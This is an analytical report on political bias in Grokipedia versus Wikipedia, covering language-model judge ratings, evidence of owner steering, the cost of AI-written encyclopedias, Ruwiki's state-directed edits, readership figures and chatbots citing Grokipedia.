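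On average, the judges rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's as biased. Biased articles were more often favourable than hostile, especially on Grokipedia. All four judges found Grokipedia less neutral, but much of the gap comes from Claude, by far the strictest judge, which found bias in 85 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 65 percent of Wikipedia's. Without Claude, the averages would be about 24 and 18 percent.

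To see which politicians benefited, the researchers assigned each politician their party's scores on nine traits, as rated by political scientists, and estimated how much each trait changes a rating when the others stay fixed. On Grokipedia, ratings rose by 0.221 points for each standard deviation (a unit for how far the politicians typically spread around their average) towards right-wing economics, meaning support for a smaller economic role for government. If two politicians are alike in every other trait, but one is one standard deviation to the right of the average on economics and the other is one to the left, the model predicts a rating about 0.44 points higher for the politician on the right. That is a little under half a step on the scale. On Wikipedia, the predicted difference is 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

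| Trait of the politician's party | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing on economics | −0.005 | 0.221* |
| Supports equality for LGBT people | 0.077* | −0.095* |
| Open to immigration | 0.036* | 0.026 |
| Supports equality for women at work | 0.005 | −0.050* |
| Committed to democratic norms | 0.038 | 0.119* |
| Avoids populist rhetoric | −0.025 | −0.066* |
| Rejects claims of cultural superiority | −0.024 | −0.047* |

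An asterisk marks a coefficient that is statistically distinguishable from zero. The two traits missing from the table had no clear effect in either encyclopedia.

Wikipedia favours politicians whose parties are liberal on LGBT rights and immigration, which partly supports Musk's complaint. But Grokipedia reverses the tilt on LGBT rights, from 0.077 to −0.095, rather than removing it. Its largest tilt is on economics, where the judges found no tilt in Wikipedia. Grokipedia also treats politicians committed to democratic norms more favourably, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is a far-right encyclopedia.

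Most language models lean somewhat left, so the judges may rate a fair article about a free-market minister as flattering. But they should then do the same with Wikipedia's articles, where politicians' economic views made no difference to the ratings. A leaning that affects both encyclopedias equally can't explain the gap between them. To produce the gap, the judges would have to react to something in Grokipedia's style that happens to be more common in its articles on right-wing politicians.

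Grok also rated its own encyclopedia as slightly less neutral than Wikipedia. Its ratings were on average 0.42 points from neutral for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues take this as proof that the political pattern is in the articles and not in the judges. The ratings don't prove this, because the averages measure the amount of bias but not its direction, and the researchers do not report the economic coefficient for Grok alone.

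The definition of neutrality might also have favored Wikipedia by matching its own standard, so the researchers removed the definition and had the judges rate 100 pairs again. The rating was the same in 86 percent of cases and kept its direction in 94 percent. The wording of the definition is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. Wikipedia may still have influenced the ratings, because language models learn from it and may have absorbed its standards for how an encyclopedia should sound.

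The most serious gap is that no people rated the articles. The four judges were language models, and all four chose the same rating only 24 percent of the time, although they were usually within one step of one another. So the 0.44 points measure how four language models rated the articles, and readers with different politics might see a larger tilt or none.

### Whether anyone steered it

Even if Grokipedia's articles lean to the right, xAI may not have told Grok to slant them. Vlahos and colleagues leave open whether the tilt they found comes from Grok's training data or from the way xAI prompted it. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which could make politicians seem further apart politically without anyone asking for it. A general rule about sources could also favor Musk without mentioning him. Grokipedia accepts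 people's published statements about themselves as valid sources, so Musk's account of his own views can displace what journalists report about him, as Prospect points out.

Grok itself may also lean to the right. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and forbade them to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent. Forced choices exaggerate a model's lean, since a model with a slight preference could name the same party every time. The test also used Grok 4.7, a later model than the one that wrote Grokipedia's launch articles.

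Koch and Posztos tested directly whether Grokipedia favours Musk's allies. They compared the biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had spent nothing. The first group's biographies moved right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test can rule out only strong favouritism, equal to at least about half the usual shift for Republicans.

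The best evidence that Musk steers Grok concerns its answers as a chatbot rather than its encyclopedia articles. A user complained to him that Grok had called misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Musk had its answers changed, according to a New York Times investigation that The Forward describes. The next day Grok named low fertility rates, one of Musk's main preoccupations. Grokipedia's article on pronatalism, the view that people should have more children, has a long section in favour, and the criticisms come nearly 4,000 words later. This is consistent with steering, but Grok could have picked up the preference in training, without any instruction about the encyclopedia.

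If xAI turned Musk's promise to "purge out the propaganda" into instructions for Grok, those instructions could have pushed articles to the right even if their wording only required balance. 404 Media found pages containing the stray words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which look like a trace of an instruction to Grok about sources.

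## Whether AI-written encyclopedias could divide readers into camps with different facts

A partisan reference work is one that somebody builds or steers to favour a political camp. One that leans without anyone intending it is biased but not partisan in this sense, and Grokipedia could be either. The worry about partisan encyclopedias is that people on the left and the right could consult different ones and end up believing different things about the same events. The argument has four premises:

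1. A single owner can now produce a full-sized encyclopedia quickly and cheaply.
2. The owner can steer its contents.
3. Readers will choose the encyclopedia that matches their politics.
4. The encyclopedias will disagree about facts that matter.

AI-written encyclopedias could divide readers into camps with different facts only if all four conditions were met. A cheap, slanted encyclopedia would not divide readers if nobody read it, and a popular one would not if it had the same facts as its rivals.

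### What it costs to make one

Conservapedia, which started in 2006, is the work of volunteers who rejected Wikipedia's neutrality rule and wanted an encyclopedia for American conservatives and fundamentalist Christians. They wrote it from scratch, so it could grow only as fast as like-minded volunteers wrote articles. It has never had nearly as many readers as Wikipedia.

Copying an encyclopedia is much faster than writing one. Ruwiki, a Russian site that appeared in June 2023, began with the 1.9 million articles of the Russian Wikipedia. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had headed the organization that supported Wikipedia in Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) quotes him describing how articles are adapted to Russian law, first by "deleting everything that raises even the slightest doubt" and later with the involvement of lawyers. Qiuwen Baike, a 2023 fork of the Chinese Wikipedia, adapts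 its articles to Chinese government policies. Ruwiki added AI features only later, so Wikipedia's licence had made large partisan encyclopedias possible before language models could write them. Language models make it possible to rewrite millions of articles, or write new ones, without a staff.

*LLMpedia* gives an idea of the price. Two researchers in Dresden had a language model write an article from memory about the engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to related subjects. Software removed links that were duplicates or too general, the model wrote articles on the remaining subjects, and the process repeated. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced 1,008,947 articles this way. The project spent about $3,500 on paid AI services, including trial runs and fact-checking, or about a third of a cent per article. (It also ran two other models on its own computers, which the figure leaves out.)

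These articles are not a finished reference work. The model wrote them without looking anything up, and only 57 percent of the subjects in a random sample had a Wikipedia article to check against. For those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68 percent of the model's claims, contradicted 1 percent, and neither confirmed nor refuted the rest. Grokipedia's articles are much longer and have citations, so they presumably cost more. But even at a hundred times LLMpedia's price, six million articles would cost about two million dollars, which a billionaire or a government could easily afford. Grokipedia's five-month standstill suggests that maintaining such an encyclopedia may be harder than producing it.

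### How far an owner can steer it

The best-documented case of steering is Ruwiki, a fork of Russian Wikipedia. For *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) looked up 1,925,452 Russian Wikipedia articles on Ruwiki between May and September 2023. If Ruwiki's latest version of an article also appeared in the article's Wikipedia history, they counted it as an untouched copy. Otherwise, they compared it with the last version the two sites had shared to isolate Ruwiki's edits.

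The editors had changed only 1.75 percent of the articles, and in nearly half of those they had altered only things like tags, references or images, not the text. But the changed articles accounted for 14.2 percent of the Russian Wikipedia's page views. The editors had changed 77.5 percent of the articles connected with both Russia and Ukraine. They replaced "Donetsk Oblast", the name of a Ukrainian region, with "Donetsk People's Republic", removed words such as "invasion" and "war", and replaced Ukrainian government sources with Russian ones.

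A language model sorted the edits by type and checked its own sorting, so the shares are rough. About 44 percent of the edits concerned territory, sanctions or the vocabulary of the war, and many of the others were routine maintenance. The study leaves out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote themselves. More than half of the edits were made during weekday working hours, compared with 40 percent on the Russian Wikipedia, and Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that Ruwiki may have paid its editors. So a government could slant an encyclopedia by changing very few articles, but it needed people who knew which ones to change.

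A single instruction may be enough to make a language model slant an encyclopedia article. The LLMpedia paper had three models write as a neutral scientist, a left-leaning author or a conservative, and then counted politically loaded words. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words like "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative ones, which used 2.3 more words per thousand about development. On the US civil rights movement, the left-leaning articles gave more space to grassroots organizers and the conservative ones to established institutions. On ancient Babylon, the political vocabulary did not differ detectably. Much like Ruwiki's editors, the models slanted articles where the subject allowed it.

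An owner may still find it hard to shift a model's general outlook. In an essay published shortly before Grokipedia's launch, Yasseri cites a test in which four leading models answered 2,500 political questions. Grok's answers were left of centre, though closer to the centre than those of the other three. A year later, it picked Republicans in nearly all the midterm races it was asked about. The two tests are too different to show whether Grok's outlook had changed in between.

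### Who reads Grokipedia

Several companies estimate how many people visit Grokipedia, and their methods differ.

| Period | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | US visits in one day | 460,000 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | US visits per day | 35,000 |
| November 2025 | All visits | 8.65 million |
| January 2026 | Clicks from Google | 3.2 million |
| February 2026 | Visits from search engines | 1.16 million |
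| April 2026 | Visits from search engines | under 210,000 |
| June 2026 | All visits | 6.7 million |

The 92 percent fall in the two weeks after launch covers only American visitors. According to DemandSage's *Grokipedia Statistics (2026)*, the United States supplied 15 percent of the site's traffic, which is consistent with the total of 8.65 million visits in November. By June, monthly visits were about a quarter lower than in November.

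Google sent Grokipedia almost no readers in November and millions in January, then ranked the site much lower in early February. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, made the February and April estimates. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Grokipedia fell again in Google's results in August. This rise and fall is poor evidence that readers choose an encyclopedia by its politics, because someone who clicks on a search result about a power station is choosing an answer and may not notice whose encyclopedia it is in.

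Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, estimated in March that search engines brought Wikipedia about 2.1 billion page views a month, 1,615 times Grokipedia's 1.3 million. Law also found that Wikipedia pages had an average of 24 images and Grokipedia pages had none, although Musk had promised better use of images. Gildersleve thought from the start that Grokipedia compared poorly with Wikipedia because it lacked many of the functions that let Wikipedia's readers take part.

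Grokipedia's own view counter probably overstates its readership. It records over 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama, which DiResta and Robertson treat as a sign of significant readership. But at seven or eight million visits a month, the whole site would have had only about 70 million visits by the time they wrote. Automated programs probably account for many of the views.

Visit counts do not show how visitors vote or whether they believed what they read. Several right-wing figures welcomed the site, including the Russian philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, who said its article about him was better than Wikipedia's. This hints at political sorting, but a few admirers are weak evidence about ordinary readers. Researchers could survey people of different politics about which encyclopedia they trust. To find out whether reading Grokipedia changes beliefs, they would have to randomly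 assign people to read either its article or Wikipedia's on the same subject and question them afterwards.

A government can also steer readers to an encyclopedia without waiting for them to choose it. The Economist's *The Kremlin is rewriting Wikipedia* describes advertisements for Ruwiki across Moscow in late 2023. Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news site, reported that Russia's government services portal advertised Ruwiki in a mass email in June 2025. In December 2025 Ruwiki became available inside Sferum, an educational platform, according to *Ruwiki (Wikipedia fork)*. If this promotion works, it will divide Russians from readers abroad rather than one Russian party from another.

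### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Grokipedia also reaches people who never visit it. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that GPT-5.2, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, had cited Grokipedia in the newspaper's tests. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, the topics included the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell and Richard Evans, a British historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. Evans had complained two months earlier that his Grokipedia entry contained several false statements.

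GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia on some famous controversies, including misinformation about the Capitol riot, alleged media bias against Trump, and HIV/AIDS, according to Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* The article suggests that the model turns to Grokipedia when it has few other sources. The Verge reported a week later that Google's AI search features and Gemini model, Microsoft's Copilot, and the search engine Perplexity similarly used Grokipedia mostly for obscure or very specific questions.

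OpenAI told The Guardian that its web search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. OpenAI also applies safety filters to some kinds of links, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 Faces Questions Over Grokipedia Citations in Responses*. OpenAI's reply to The Guardian leaves open whether it considers Grokipedia reliable. xAI has answered reporters' questions about Grokipedia with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies".

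Reporters chose the questions in these tests, so the results can't show how often ordinary users see Grokipedia cited. A citation also doesn't prove that the chatbot repeated a slant or an error. Law's March 2026 count covers far more answers. It comes from a database kept by Ahrefs, the marketing-software company where he works, and includes 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Wikipedia was cited about 70 times as often as Grokipedia but got 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines. Relative to that traffic, Grokipedia was cited about 23 times as often as Wikipedia.

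ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited Grokipedia most. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, seldom did. Law thinks this is because AI Overviews rely on the top results, where Grokipedia rarely appears. The count is nine months old, and Grokipedia has since become even less visible in Google and rewritten many of its articles.

Citations like these would not divide readers into camps. Suppose a Grokipedia article overstates a claim, and reading it makes people 10 percentage points more confident that the claim is true. If only conservatives read the article, the gap in confidence between conservatives and liberals changes by 10 points. If a chatbot repeats the claim to both groups, both become 10 points more confident, so both are a little more wrong but the gap stays the same.

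This assumes both groups use the same chatbots and trust them equally. If conservatives mostly asked Grok and liberals mostly asked ChatGPT, or if liberals dismissed anything with a link to Grokipedia, the gap could grow after all.

### How much the encyclopedias would disagree

The camps would have different facts only if their encyclopedias contradicted each other or left out different things. Ruwiki contradicts Wikipedia outright. Meduza's *Grokipedia vs. Ruwiki* (2025), published three days after Grokipedia's launch, compared how the encyclopedias treat the war in Ukraine. Ruwiki's article, "Hostilities in Ukraine", opens by calling the war "an indirect military confrontation between Russia and the United States and NATO". It describes the 2014 Maidan revolution as a Western-backed coup and presents the invasion as defensive.

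Grokipedia's article acknowledged that Russia "initiated a full-scale invasion". But its second sentence gave Russia's stated aims, including "denazifying" Ukraine and protecting Russian speakers from "alleged persecution", without adding that no Nazis govern Ukraine and there was no systematic persecution. Meduza calls this false balance. Readers of Ruwiki and Wikipedia would disagree about who attacked whom. A Grokipedia reader would know that Russia attacked Ukraine, but might still take Russia's stated reasons more seriously than they deserve.

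Each encyclopedia's omissions follow its owner's interests. Grokipedia's article on Vladimir Putin did not mention the International Criminal Court's warrant for his arrest, while Ruwiki's mentioned it briefly. Ruwiki's article on Donald Trump gave his criminal conviction in the second sentence and devoted a section to his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, which Grokipedia left out. The Kremlin evidently had little reason to protect Trump's reputation. These examples come from a handful of launch-week articles that Meduza picked for their politics.

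Most Grokipedia articles contain too much Wikipedia material for the two encyclopedias to differ much on basic facts. Law compared 10,000 Grokipedia articles with the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.79. As a baseline, pairs of articles on different subjects averaged 0.62. Two articles can still score high when a fact has been changed.

LLMpedia's political versions did not use Wikipedia as a draft, and they too differed mainly in emphasis. The researchers calculated the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, counting only those it either supported or contradicted. For the same model and topic, this share differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between the neutral, left-leaning and conservative versions. But the measure ignores omissions, as the researchers acknowledge, so an article on Putin could leave out the arrest warrant and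 still get a perfect score.

AI-written encyclopedias might drift further apart if they stopped using Wikipedia. In the LLMpedia project, three models each generated an encyclopedia starting from the same subject, Vannevar Bush, with no political instruction. Only 7.3 percent of the subjects they covered appeared in all three. Readers of such encyclopedias might know about different people and events, even before they disagreed about any of them.

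### The case for and against rivals

Yasseri accepts that Wikipedia is biased. Its editors are self-selected, 80 to 90 percent of those on the English version are men, and they can use only what others have published. He defends Wikipedia because its edit histories, talk pages and warnings on disputed claims let readers see the bias and correct it. He argues that a language model gives readers one smooth account that hides how much experts disagree. He would rather have Musk and other critics recruit editors with different views, or edit articles themselves, than build a new encyclopedia.

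This assumes that critics who join have a fair chance of winning an argument. Conservatives who think Wikipedia's list of reliable sources excludes their newspapers can see the rule but may be unable to change it. For them, a rival encyclopedia may be the only way to publish what Wikipedia's rules keep out. But Grokipedia gives them less control than Wikipedia does, because Grok decides on every suggestion.

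David Swan of The Sydney Morning Herald worries less about Musk's bias than about how easily others could do the same. "Other billionaires and authoritarian regimes are watching," he wrote. Ruwiki and Qiuwen Baike show that governments were doing this before Grokipedia, but a language model could save the next government the cost of editors. Partisan encyclopedias can also influence the language models trained on them. Trokhymovych and colleagues report that Ruwiki's founder plans to use it to train language models. They cite an earlier study in which AI systems associated political concepts with different adjectives depending on whether they were trained on Wikipedia or on a nationally regulated encyclopedia. Chatbots trained this way could divide countries even if nobody read the encyclopedias.

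One advantage of having rival encyclopedias is that each can expose what the others leave out. Ruwiki's section on Epstein reveals the gap in Grokipedia, and Adair found criticism of his own work in Grokipedia that Wikipedia lacked. This helps only if somebody compares them. Few readers will look up the same person in two encyclopedias, but editors and researchers might, and software can help. *LLMpedia* now has a website that shows articles by different models, or with different political instructions, side by side. Wikipedia's editors have ruled out Grokipedia as a source, but they can still use it to find things to check, then cite the original documents.

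Grokipedia's dependence on Wikipedia makes separate sets of facts less likely for now. Even on Musk's own social network, X, the Community Notes that users add to correct posts cite Wikipedia more than any other outside source, according to Yasseri. These shared facts therefore depend on volunteers continuing to write Wikipedia. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia has fallen by 8 percent in a year. On Law's estimate of Wikipedia's search traffic alone, that would be more than 160 million page views a month, and Grokipedia's 6.7 million visits could explain only a small part of it. Gildersleve blames AI tools more generally, because they take Wikipedia's content and its audience, and people who never visit Wikipedia are unlikely to start editing it.
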